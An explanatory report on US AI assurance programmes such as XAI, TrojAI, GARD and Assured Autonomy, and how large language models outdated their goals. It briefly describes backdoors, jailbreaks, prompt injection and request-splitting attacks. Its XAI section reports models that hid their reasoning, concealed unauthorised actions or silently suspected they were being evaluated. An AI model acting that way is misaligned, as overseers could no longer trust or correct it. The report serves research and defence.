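# Government AI assurance programmes overtaken by the shift to foundation models

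## What the programmes were built to assure, and what language models changed

AI assurance is the work of producing evidence that an AI system will behave acceptably in its intended use, including under attack. Between about 2016 and 2019, several governments designed multi-year research programmes to advance it. Many came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which serves the US Defense Department, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), its counterpart for the US intelligence agencies. Different programmes pursued AI systems that could explain their outputs, systems that resist deception, mathematical checks on behaviour, or ways to find sabotage hidden inside a model.

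The programmes' designers mostly had in mind image classifiers and small agents that play games or steer a vehicle. While several of the programmes were still running, large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, became the AI systems that most people and organisations used. Much of what the programmes had planned to measure does not easily apply to LLMs.

### How a fixed-term programme works

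A DARPA programme has an end date from the start. According to an archived DARPA page from 2016, programmes last three to five years on average, after which the agency moves its resources to other priorities. A single programme manager conceives and runs each programme. To win approval, the manager answers the Heilmeier Catechism, eight questions that George Heilmeier drew up when he directed the agency in the 1970s. They include how long the work will take and what the mid-term and final "exams" will be, so the manager has to describe the final test years before it takes place.

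Managers themselves come and go. They typically serve less than five years, according to DARPA's *Program Managers*, and IARPA hires on similar terms. New IARPA managers also take over programmes from colleagues who leave, which means that the person who judges a milestone is often not the one who set it. (A milestone is a result that a programme commits itself to reach by a stated date or phase.)

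Once the idea is approved, the agency usually holds a proposers' day, where researchers comment on the plan, and then publishes a solicitation, a public document that states the goals, metrics and schedule and invites proposals. In the United States this is usually a Broad Agency Announcement (BAA). The research teams that win funding are called performers. IARPA selects them by competition and gives each a defined statement of work, which contract rules make hard to broaden very far later.

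The work then runs in phases, each with its own goals, and the agency can continue, change or stop the funding when a phase ends. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), the solicitation for a programme on attacks that fool AI systems, divided 48 months into phases of 12, 18 and 18 months. IARPA's TrojAI programme, which looked for hidden sabotage in AI models, began with a simpler plan. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019) offered one base year and one option year, and money for the second year depended on satisfactory performance and available funds.

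A separate test team evaluates the performers' work. In TrojAI, performers handed over software, and the test team ran it on its own machines against AI models the performers had never seen. Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, said in *Quantum Leaps*, a 2016 Trajectory Magazine feature, that testing took about a quarter of a programme's budget, or around $2.5 million a year for a typical unclassified programme. He also estimated that about 20 percent of IARPA's programmes end short of a solution, so an early stop or a missed target is fairly ordinary and isn't evidence that new technology overtook the programme.

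The test team has to start building or choosing its test material early, and doing so makes a guess about what AI will look like part of the programme.

### Classifiers, agents and language models

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. The label with the highest score is its output. Engineers train it on labelled pictures, adjusting the numbers inside the network (its weights) until the scores match the labels. A traffic-sign classifier with five labels can only output one of those five, even when the picture contains no traffic sign.

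At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent receives an observation and picks an action, and training adjusts it to collect as much reward as possible. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on TrojAI, describes a small example named LavaWorld. The agent crosses a grid towards a green square and sees only a seven-by-seven block of squares in front of it. A formula defines good behaviour in this task. If the agent arrives after *t* steps out of a permitted *T*, it earns 1 − 0.9*t*/*T*, so a quick crossing earns close to 1 and a slow one little more than 0.1. If it steps into lava, the run ends and it earns nothing.

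A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Given a prompt, it writes a continuation one small piece at a time. Depending on the prompt, the same model can translate a letter, fix a program or argue about history. When OpenAI (2020) opened access to its early models, it contrasted their general-purpose "text in, text out" interface with AI systems built for a single use. LLMs are the main kind of foundation model, a term that *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced for models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

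### Five assumptions about the system under test

Five assumptions about the AI system were common in the programmes of this period and in the research behind them. They were reasonable, since each made some kind of test possible. The designers also knew the technology would change. The TrojAI solicitation allowed for text in later stages, and DARPA listed text as an optional extra in GARD. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on attacks against machine-learning models and defences against them, compares the older research with work on LLMs and finds the newer problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. Most of the contrasts below appear in that comparison.

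The programmes' designers expected a model to do one task and choose from a fixed list of outputs. TrojAI's first test models were to sort images resembling traffic signs into five classes. A tester can list all 5 × 4 = 20 ways such a model could mistake one sign for another. Nobody can draw up such a list for a chatbot that can write any text. The shift to language models also broke down the task categories that test teams had relied on. TrojAI began its language work with separate rounds for judging the sentiment of a text, picking out names and answering questions, and Reese and colleagues recount how general-purpose LLMs then took over all of these tasks.

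Model size mattered because scoring a detector of hidden sabotage takes many models, some clean and some sabotaged, and each provides only one test case. For the June 2020 round, TrojAI's test team produced 1,200 image classifiers of roughly 0.1 gigabytes each. For the LLM round of April 2024, it produced 24 models of nearly 13 gigabytes each, and only 12 of them were for testing. With 12 test models, one wrong verdict changes a detector's accuracy by about eight percentage points. Training an LLM from scratch can cost millions of dollars, as Rando and colleagues point out, which rules out the older practice of training fresh clean and sabotaged versions for comparison. A test team can modify a ready-made model instead, but when TrojAI's testers did this with image models, the weights barely changed from the original, which in some ways made the sabotage easier to find.

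An LLM's answers are also harder to mark than a classifier's. If a classifier reads a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, it is wrong, and the tester knew the right answer before the test began. If a chatbot responds to a request for bomb-making instructions with a page of confident text, most people could not tell whether the design would work. Researchers now often use another LLM to do the marking, but Rando and colleagues note that many of these automated judges count any answer short of a refusal as a success for the attacker, even when the content is harmless. Testers also have to measure usefulness, because a chatbot that refuses every request gets a perfect safety score but is useless, and no single test set covers everything people do with an LLM. Some researchers argue that the problem has become simpler, because a model should never explain how to make explosives, whatever the context.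 That makes the rule simpler but not much easier to check, since the same knowledge can be worded in so many ways.

DARPA limited GARD to attacks that use manipulated inputs, including poisoned training data, to make a system misbehave. Two such attacks recur throughout the programmes. An adversarial example is an input altered to make the model get it wrong. A common research rule let the attacker change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour planted in the model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a sticky note on a stop sign. In both cases, the tester can compare a normal input with a doctored one.

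An attacker may not need to doctor anything to misuse an LLM. One known method is to break a harmful request into several innocent questions and ask them one by one. Someone who holds the model's weights can also retrain it until its safeguards stop working. If an LLM reads web pages or email for a user, an attacker can put instructions in that text, a technique known as prompt injection. Reese and colleagues write that the threats now include some they "did not originally imagine", among them jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and models that generate insecure code. They also mention deceptive behaviour by AI agents, which would not require an outside attacker.

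Finally, the programmes were designed for evaluators who had the whole model. The U.S. Army Research Office promised TrojAI's performers the architecture, weights and source code, reasoning that a customer who buys an AI system might have all of these. GARD did cover attackers who can only send queries, but its evaluators still had full access to the model. An evaluator of a commercial chatbot can often only send text and read the replies. The company can update the model or the filters around it without notice, so a result from March may not describe the system running in April. Evaluators can avoid these limits when a developer publishes a model's weights, and TrojAI could start on LLMs only after one did so. Evaluators who need full access therefore study open models, which may not be the ones that matter most to the agency paying for the work.

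After a decade of effort, the problem of protecting image classifiers against tiny pixel changes was still largely unsolved when Rando and colleagues wrote. They also report an opposing view, that LLM security looks so much harder partly because researchers have moved from simplified exercises to realistic attackers. A programme that stayed with image classifiers in 2023 was therefore still working on an open scientific question, though it was unclear how far its answers would help with a chatbot.

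### When the models arrived

In October 2018, before either the GARD or the TrojAI solicitation came out, Google released BERT, an early language model that developers usually adapted to one task at a time. BERT fitted the older assumptions fairly well. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and access only through its own interface. ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) presented it as a model that answers follow-up questions, admits mistakes and rejects inappropriate requests, so refusal became another behaviour to test. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, one of the first large models whose weights outside researchers could obtain. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, began to spread with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, and agents that use software tools to carry out longer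 tasks spread soon afterwards. By late 2026 the strongest models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

DARPA told GARD proposers to assume a start on December 1, 2019. On that schedule, GPT-3 appeared in month 7 of 48, ChatGPT in month 36, and LLaMA in month 39, when the last phase was already under way.

### Rewritten, narrowed or expired

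A programme's goal can meet such a change in three ways.

- A **rewritten** goal is one that the agency openly replaced or extended, on the record, before the programme ended. A new phase with a new objective counts.
- A **narrowed** goal kept its wording while the work covered only part of what the words had come to mean. Imagine a promise to secure "language systems" from a time when these were sentiment classifiers, with performers who still test only sentiment classifiers after chatbots are everywhere.
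- An **expired** goal ran in its original form until the programme ended, whatever had changed outside. It need not have failed. Performers can meet a goal about image classifiers in full and leave it behind.

Whether a goal counts as narrowed or expired depends a good deal on how it was worded. If the imaginary promise had named sentiment classifiers, the same work would have covered all of it, and the goal would have expired.

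Four kinds of document help show which outcome occurred. The solicitation gives the starting point, but some leave a lot open. In TrojAI, the agencies planned to set each stage's exact parameters as the programme went along, so a new kind of test model does not necessarily mean a new goal. For DARPA, the budget books that the Defense Department sends to Congress every year briefly describe what a programme has done and what it will do next. A change of wording from one year to the next can date a change of direction. IARPA has no comparable public record because its overall budget is classified. Evaluation rounds are probably the strongest evidence, because they record what performers had to handle and when. Final reports explain more, but the people who ran the programme usually write them, with hindsight.

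Programme web pages are limited evidence of whether a programme changed its goals. DARPA does not update archived descriptions after a programme ends, so old wording may mean only that nobody edited the page. A manager can also redirect a team in a meeting without leaving a public record. If the public documents record no change of goal, one may still have happened, but there is no basis for assuming it did.

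## DARPA's Explainable AI programme, 2017 to 2021

DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) programme tried to make AI systems give reasons for their answers. DARPA formulated the programme in 2015 and funded the research from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*, 2021). At the time, the most accurate models, deep neural networks, were often the hardest to understand, while simple models such as decision trees were easy to follow but less accurate. DARPA wanted models that people could understand without giving up much accuracy.

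### The plan and its measures

David Gunning, who managed the programme, presented it to possible bidders on August 11, 2016. His slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), said users should be able to understand AI systems, trust them appropriately and manage them effectively. Trust has to be appropriate because a user who accepts a wrong recommendation is as badly off as one who ignores a right one. By users, Gunning meant people who depend on an AI system at work, not the engineers who build it. He listed six questions they would ask: why the system did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct an error.

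Each team chose one or both of two challenge areas. In data analytics, a model classifies events in large collections of video, images and other data, and an intelligence analyst decides which results to pursue and which to dismiss as false alarms. In autonomy, a reinforcement-learning agent flies simulated missions, and an operator reviews what it did before deciding which tasks to give it next.

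Work began in May 2017, with an 18-month phase followed by a 30-month one (Gunning and Aha, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, 2019). Eleven teams built explainable systems. A twelfth, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation. In his slides, Gunning had expected each team that built a system to receive between $800,000 and $2 million a year.

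The slides proposed five measures of a good explanation:

- **User satisfaction:** how clear and useful do users say the explanation is?
- **Mental model:** do users understand how the system works, well enough to predict what it will do?
- **Task performance:** do users make better decisions with the explanation than without it?
- **Trust:** do users rely on the system when they should, and only then?
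- **Correctability:** can users find and fix the system's errors? Gunning marked this one as "extra credit".

Gunning and Aha admitted that an automatic score would have been convenient but insisted on experiments with people. Their plan compared a system giving full explanations with the same system giving partial explanations or none, and with a standard system that could not produce explanations. Such experiments were uncommon; an earlier review of 312 papers from 2014 to 2020, cited in *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024), found that only 22 percent reported a study with users.

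The plan was much less specific about how well users had to perform. Its milestones were to demonstrate systems, undergo evaluations and deliver software. The slides set no target score for users, so a team could in principle complete every milestone without its explanations helping anyone.

Two parts of the plan changed. In 2016, and again in Gunning's 2017 update, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the second phase was to consist of "comparative evaluations" on common problems. By 2019 Gunning and Aha called these "government evaluations", on problems that the developers and the evaluator selected. The psychology team's task also shrank, from building a computational model of explanation, which is software that predicts how well an explanation will work, to developing a theoretical one. Gunning and Aha give no reason for either change, and they kept the programme's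 overall goal.

### Explaining a picture by covering parts of it

Many of the explanations for image models were saliency maps, which are heat maps laid over a picture to show the parts that mattered most for the model's output. XAI partly funded a method for making them that needs no access to the model's insides. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Draw a coarse grid of 7 × 7 cells and switch each cell on or off at random.
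2. Enlarge the grid to the size of the picture, soften its edges and shift it by a random amount. Darken the picture wherever the grid is off.
3. Run the classifier on the darkened picture and record its score for one label, such as "cow".
4. Repeat this thousands of times with new grids. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 for one network and 8,000 for another.
5. For each pixel, average the scores, giving more weight to the runs in which that pixel was visible.

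Written as a formula, the importance of a pixel *p* is

S(*p*) ≈ [f(*I*₁)·M₁(*p*) + … + f(*I*ₙ)·Mₙ(*p*)] / (*n* · E[M])

Here f(*I*ᵢ) is the score for the *i*-th darkened picture, Mᵢ(*p*) is the pixel's visibility in that picture, from 0 to 1, and E[M] is the average visibility. If the score for "cow" averages 0.6 in the runs that show one animal's head and 0.2 in those that show a patch of grass, the head appears hotter on the map than the grass. The grid is coarse because darkening single pixels creates sharp patterns that can confuse a classifier, and because there are too many such patterns to sample well.

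In one example, a classifier reported a cow in a photo of sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suggested that the training pictures had contained few black sheep. A developer could respond by adding more pictures of them.

Petsiuk and colleagues tested their maps by deleting pixels from the picture, most important first, and measuring how fast the classifier's score fell. A faster fall gives a smaller area under the curve, so lower is better. On one standard network, RISE scored 0.108, compared with 0.122 for LIME, an earlier method that also needs no access to the network's internals, and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, which needs that access. The researchers argued that leaving people out made the test fairer, because a classifier might recognise a car by the road under it, and a human judge would mark down a map that correctly showed the road.

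DARPA wanted to know whether saliency maps help users, as well as whether they are true to the model. Evidence on whether they help came late. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) found 68 user studies of saliency maps in 52 publications, most of which appeared after 2020, when the programme was nearly over.

### Explaining an agent by splitting its reward

A game-playing agent of the kind XAI studied estimates, for every action open to it, how much reward will follow, and picks the action with the highest estimate. A single number per action gives a user nothing to reason about. A team at Oregon State University, one of the eleven, split the number into parts. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, built a simple strategy game in which a tank must attack one of four quadrants at each turn, gaining points for harming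 enemies and losing them for harming friends. The agent had six small networks, one for each type of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one. Its estimate for action *a* in situation *s* was their sum:

Q(*s*, *a*) = Q₁(*s*, *a*) + Q₂(*s*, *a*) + … + Q₆(*s*, *a*)

The screen showed the six values for each action as coloured bars. If the agent attacked one fort and spared another, a user could compare the two sets of bars and see, for example, that expected damage to friends had determined the choice. The agent chose by adding up these values, so the bars necessarily gave an accurate account of its decision. Saliency maps accompanied the bars, and the software made them by changing one property of an object at a time, such as turning a friend into an enemy, and recording how far each bar moved.

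Anderson and colleagues tested this on 124 people at the university, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. They randomly assigned each two-hour session to one of four conditions: reward bars, saliency maps, both, or neither. At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted the agent's move, then saw what it did along with any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions for four basic ideas, such as the aim of maximising the score.

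People who had both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than people who had neither (p = 0.005; a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 200 tries if explanations made no difference). Neither kind alone produced a significant improvement. The bars also helped some people notice a flaw, which was that the agent expected heavy penalties for hurting its friends even when it was attacking enemies. All eight participants who noticed this had seen the bars. Success at predicting the agent's decisions varied a great deal from one decision to the next, and no group improved over the session.

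### A helper with planted faults

A second team, led by Charles River Analytics, had a harder time. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) is an unusually frank account of its difficulties. The team began with an agent that played the Atari game Amidar about as well as a person and seemed to dodge its enemies cleverly, but their software could not produce a sensible explanation of its behaviour. After much debugging, they tested the agent itself by removing enemies or marking parts of the board as already visited, and its score collapsed. The agent had memorised good moves for familiar situations, so the software had no general reasoning to explain. Agents trained with other methods generalised somewhat better, but every agent the team tried did worse when its surroundings changed even slightly.

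The team then moved to a small custom scenario in the strategy game StarCraft II, where a person defends a base and can hand half the soldiers to an AI helper. Their explanation system, CAMEL, varied conditions in the game, recorded how the helper's actions changed, and built a causal model from the results. It could then show the user which factors, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the map, had led to an action.

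Choosing which factors to show was difficult because many different changes would have altered the same action. Druce and colleagues use an example from philosophy in which flowers die because nobody watered them. Either the gardener or the Queen of England could have saved them, but people see only the gardener's failure as the explanation. The team had no general way to automate that judgement.

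For the final study, Druce and colleagues made the helper fail in about a third of the attacks, under conditions such as an enemy in the bottom left of the map while the player had an odd number of soldiers. This was close to planting a trojan. Players with moderate StarCraft experience first played alone, then with the helper, and then with the helper after seeing explanations. With explanations, they understood the helper better and scored higher. Some worked out the fault and lured enemies away from the corner that triggered it. The researchers found no significant improvement without explanations, but their account does not give the number of participants. Practice may also have helped, since the explanations came last.

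The players held on to their own theories about the AI. Some decided after a few failures that it was "terrible" and avoided it. Others understood a correct explanation but still rejected it because no human would fail that way. Druce and colleagues concluded that a simpler, more predictable AI may make a better teammate than a more capable one, and that explanations have to fit the user, the task and the time available.

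Wider research suggests that DARPA was right to measure more than user satisfaction. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* summarises an analysis of 97 user studies published between 2018 and 2022, which found that explanations reliably made people feel that they understood a system but had an unclear effect on trust. Ratings can also be misleadingly low, since users may mark down a good explanation when it exposes a bad model.

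### What a heat map explains when the output is an essay

A saliency map shows which parts of the input raised the score of one label, but an essay has no such label. Petsiuk and colleagues' test of RISE on a model that writes captions shows the difficulty. The model described a photo as "A horse and carriage on a city street", and RISE drew a separate map for each word. It kept the earlier words fixed and measured how covering parts of the photo changed the probability of the next one, so the map for "carriage" took "A horse and" as given. RISE could also draw a map for "white", a word that the caption didn't contain.

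This is reasonable for a caption. For an 800-word essay, it would produce about 800 maps, each explaining one word on the assumption that all the earlier words were already there. If the essay made a mistake in its third paragraph, much of the later text would depend on that paragraph, and heat maps over the user's prompt would show little about why the model made the mistake. A tester could instead score the essay as a whole, but the map would then show what made that exact wording likely, and a different essay making the same argument would count as a different output.

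Hiding part of a text is also more likely to change its meaning than hiding part of a picture. A photo of a horse still shows a horse when a patch of sky is covered, but removing the word "not" from a prompt can reverse its meaning. Heat maps should still be of some use when an LLM does something like classification, such as answering a yes-or-no question about a contract when a lawyer wants to know which clause mattered.

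### Whether to believe what the model writes

A user can ask an LLM chatbot Gunning's six questions and get a fluent answer to each. But these answers are more output from the same model, and they may not describe what led to the original output.

For XAI, Gunning and Aha suggested training a second network to explain the first network's decisions without identifying the features it had used. In an example from Gunning's 2017 update, the explanation is that a bird is a downy woodpecker because it is black and white with a red spot on its crown. That may be true of woodpeckers even if the classifier had relied on the tree bark in the background. Petsiuk and colleagues objected that explainers trained on human justifications are not very faithful to the model they describe.

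For LLMs, there is now more direct evidence against taking a model's explanations at face value. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. He notes that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. He also mentions AI systems that tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. An explanation from such a system is worth very little without other evidence.

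Another source of evidence is the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of an LLM together. The first describes an activation in ordinary words, and the second reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the description has to contain information about the activation.

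During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so in its written answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported these findings with other methods, which was necessary because nothing in the training explicitly rewards a description for being faithful or even readable. Two networks could in principle converge on wording that helps one of them reconstruct numbers but misleads a human reader.

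Researchers are still a long way from fully explaining large models. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand a network's mechanisms completely, but has now moved towards safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate activations into text already support monitors that the company runs, though the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes that move as a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems.

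These tools mostly serve people inside AI companies who investigate and monitor models. They are much less useful to Gunning's analyst, who has to decide whether to believe a single recommendation.

### An expired goal

The shift to foundation models made XAI's goal outdated. GPT-3 came out in June 2020, in month 38 of the 48-month programme and well into its second phase, and ChatGPT followed about a year and a half after the programme ended. The programme's public documents record no move to language models. Gunning and colleagues' retrospective states nearly the same goal as the 2016 slides, and in May 2022 the U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* page (2022) still listed the aim of more explainable models with high accuracy.

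The programme's two challenge areas had always specified classification and reinforcement learning. DARPA had also promised to help users with the "emerging generation" of AI systems, which arguably included GPT-3 by the programme's last ten months, so the goal could be said to have narrowed. But few people were yet using LLMs for the kind of work DARPA had in mind when the programme ended.

The programme's measures have remained more useful than its heat maps. An evaluator today could test whether analysts can predict when an LLM will be wrong, with and without seeing its written explanations, because the experiment does not require the model to be a classifier.

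## DARPA's programmes for learning agents: Assured Autonomy and SAIL-ON

XAI produced explanations for operators who had time to read them. A self-driving vehicle may have to act before anyone can read an explanation, so its makers need evidence in advance that it will behave safely. Two other DARPA programmes dealt with machines that act on their own. Assured Autonomy, which DARPA (2017) announced that August, aimed to guarantee the safety of vehicles with learned components. SAIL-ON, which DARPA (2019) announced eighteen months later, aimed to build agents that could cope when their environment changed without warning.

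### A safety case that stays open

Engineers usually argue for a vehicle's safety with an assurance case, a chain of reasoning from evidence, such as test results, to a claim about the vehicle. Sandeep Neema's slides introducing the programme to possible bidders, *Assured Autonomy* (2017), compared two braking systems. In manual brake-by-wire, a pedal sends an electronic signal to the brakes, and established methods can show that it is safe. Those methods are not enough when a trained network brakes automatically after a camera detects an obstacle, because the network's behaviour comes from data instead of written rules. Relying on test driving would also be impractical. Neema cited a RAND estimate that showing the car was safe this way would take 11 billion miles and 500 years.

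The programme's approach was "continual assurance", in which part of the safety argument stays open to revision after the vehicle leaves the factory. Some of the evidence would be conditional, such as a proof that the steering is safe as long as the camera images resemble those used in training. Software on the vehicle would check that condition during operation and update the assurance case.

Neema's slides gave these targets:

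| Measure | 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system that tools can verify | 10+ dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 learned components | 100 dimensions, 4–6 learned components |
| Extra computing load from monitoring | – | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Pieces of conditional evidence in the assurance case | – | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
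| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | a tenth of that | a hundredth | a thousandth |

A dimension here is a quantity that describes the vehicle's state, such as its speed or heading. The last row implies that engineers would eventually need only 10 to 100 physical trials. Neema marked the numbers as illustrative and asked bidders to propose their own, so they are better evidence of DARPA's ambition than of what any team had to deliver. The slides rated the learned components only as "low", "mid" or "high" and did not specify how large a neural network the tools should handle, an omission that later mattered a great deal.

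The schedule ran for 48 months, from May 2018 to April 2022. Neema's example was an unmanned ship that would first learn to recognise other vessels and follow the rules for avoiding collisions, then learn to trail a vessel trying to get away. Teams would work in simulation for two phases and finish on a physical stand-in for the ship.

### Proving something about every picture

One of the programme's worked examples was TaxiNet, which steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Proving that it never steers badly would require a precise definition of every image the camera might take on the taxiway, and nobody has one.

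Researchers got round this by training a second network to draw the pictures. It takes four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, the error in its heading, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that vary the surroundings. They then joined this generator to the steering network to make a single network with four inputs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the combined network in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report on an annual contest between verification tools.

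A verification tool tries to prove that a network's output stays within a limit for every input in a region. A toy network shows how. It has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)  and  *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

The output is *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂, and the task is to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5.

1. The tool works out a range for each neuron. Since *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, *h*₁ lies between 0 and 1, and so does *h*₂.
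2. It adds the ranges, which puts *y* between 0 and 2. That is correct but too loose to prove the limit. The two neurons can never both reach 1, and the separate ranges have lost this connection.
3. It splits the region at *x*₁ = 0.5 and repeats the calculation. In the lower half, *h*₁ is at most 0.5 and *h*₂ at most 1. In the upper half it is the other way round. Either way, *y* is at most 1.5, which completes the proof.

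Two short calculations have covered infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot do. If the limit had been false, the tool would have looked for a counterexample, a specific input that breaks the limit. The strongest tools split less by bounding each neuron with straight-line functions of the inputs, which preserve some of the connections that plain ranges lose. They still need to split in hard cases, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons or inputs.

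The taxiing network has about 203,000 parameters. In the 2026 competition, each of 60 problems asked whether its output stayed close to a simple linear formula across a region:

*Ax* + *b* + *L* ≤ *f*(*x*) ≤ *Ax* + *b* + *U*

Here *f* is the network, *Ax* + *b* is the formula, and *L* and *U* set the permitted error. If the inequality holds, engineers can use the formula to study the aircraft's motion and add the error as a margin. The property was true in 59 cases and false in one. Nine tools got all 60 right, although one, SobolBox, relies on sampling and so doesn't strictly prove anything. A deliberately simple tool that calculates bounds without splitting solved only 15.

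These proofs are valid, but they cover only images that the generator can produce. If sunlight on a wet taxiway creates an image outside that set, the guarantee doesn't apply, and the proof gives the aircraft no way to detect this.

### Handing over to a simpler system

That gap is the reason for a run-time monitor, a separate program that checks the vehicle while it operates. Neema wanted monitors that enforce hard safety limits and detect when incoming data drift away from the training data. In a common design, the vehicle also carries a simpler controller without learned components, which engineers can verify by ordinary methods. The learned system steers until one of the monitor's checks fails. The monitor then disconnects the learned system and the simple controller takes over, perhaps only to bring the aircraft to a halt.

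Suppose an aircraft drifts sideways at half a metre per second and needs six seconds to stop. It could drift up to three metres in that time, so the monitor has to switch to the simple controller while the aircraft is more than three metres from the edge of the taxiway. With a much larger margin, the aircraft would keep stopping for harmless errors. The advantage of this design is that engineers only have to prove that the monitor switches in time and that the simple controller can recover from there, rather than that the network is always right.

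This carries over to LLMs only in part. No simple, verified program can finish an essay or a software project when the model goes wrong, so the fallback is usually to refuse or stop. Stopping a slow aircraft is nearly always safe, but stopping an AI agent halfway through moving a company's customer records may leave the records in disorder.

### How large a network the tools can handle

Assured Autonomy began when verifying even small networks was slow. A standard test uses the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons, and the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with less than two minutes allowed per problem. The table gives results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

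| Network | Parameters | Problems solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 60 of 60 |
| VGG-16 (image classifier) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, is almost 1,300 times the size of VGG-16. This ratio understates the gap between what the tools can verify and GPT-3, because some of the VGG-16 problems let only a single pixel change, which keeps the region small. The vision transformers are closer to LLMs because they use the same kind of architecture, which involves more complicated arithmetic than older networks. Their designers had limited them to two or three layers to make verification easier, but α,β-CROWN still failed on more than a third of the problems. GPT-3 is over two million times larger than these models.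 Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. But the designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, so a mistaken proof would be hard to catch, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers in other parts of the competition.

The tools may well improve quickly. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, which came second overall, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. Faster tools would still leave the question of what to prove. Researchers can write "the aircraft stays within two metres of the centre line" as an inequality, but they can't do the same for "the chatbot never gives dangerous medical advice".

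Another set of problems, safeNLP, shows how researchers currently approach language. It covers questions put to medical chatbots and users asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which a small classifier with about 4,000 parameters uses to assign the sentence to one of two classes. The researchers reword a sentence in several ways, draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting numbers, and check whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The best tools proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. The proofs don't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a counterexample may be a point in the box that matches no actual sentence. Still, safeNLP's designers suggest that a verified classifier could screen what users send to a larger system.

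### SAIL-ON: changing the rules during the game

Verification starts from a list of what can happen, and SAIL-ON dealt with events that nobody had put on that list. Its solicitation, DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defined novelty as situations that violate "implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions". Go-playing programs had beaten the best humans after millions of practice games, but under rules that never changed. Makers of driverless cars dealt with surprises by collecting more data and retraining. DARPA wanted agents that could adapt on their own, during use and after only a few examples.

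In earlier research, the people who built an agent had often also designed the unexpected changes it was tested on, so the changes were not very surprising. SAIL-ON gave the two jobs to separate teams. Six teams wrote software that altered games and image-recognition tasks, while ten built agents without knowing what the alterations would be. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), co-written by the programme's manager, Ted Senator, reviews the results and illustrates the eight types of novelty with chess. For instance, the board might gain extra columns, or every piece might move forward one square every three turns.

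A trial went like this:

1. The SAIL-ON agent and a strong conventional agent, the baseline, both practised on the ordinary game.
2. The test began with ordinary games, and the testers recorded how well each agent did.
3. At a point unknown to the agents, the testers changed something and left it changed.
4. The SAIL-ON agent had to report that something was different and keep playing as well as it could.
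5. The testers repeated the trial many times, making the change at different points.

For detection, they counted the share of trials in which the agent raised the alarm after the change and not before it, and how many games it needed to do so. For performance, they used two ratios:

NRP = (agent's score after the change) / (baseline's score before the change)

PTI = (agent's score after) / (agent's score after + baseline's score after)

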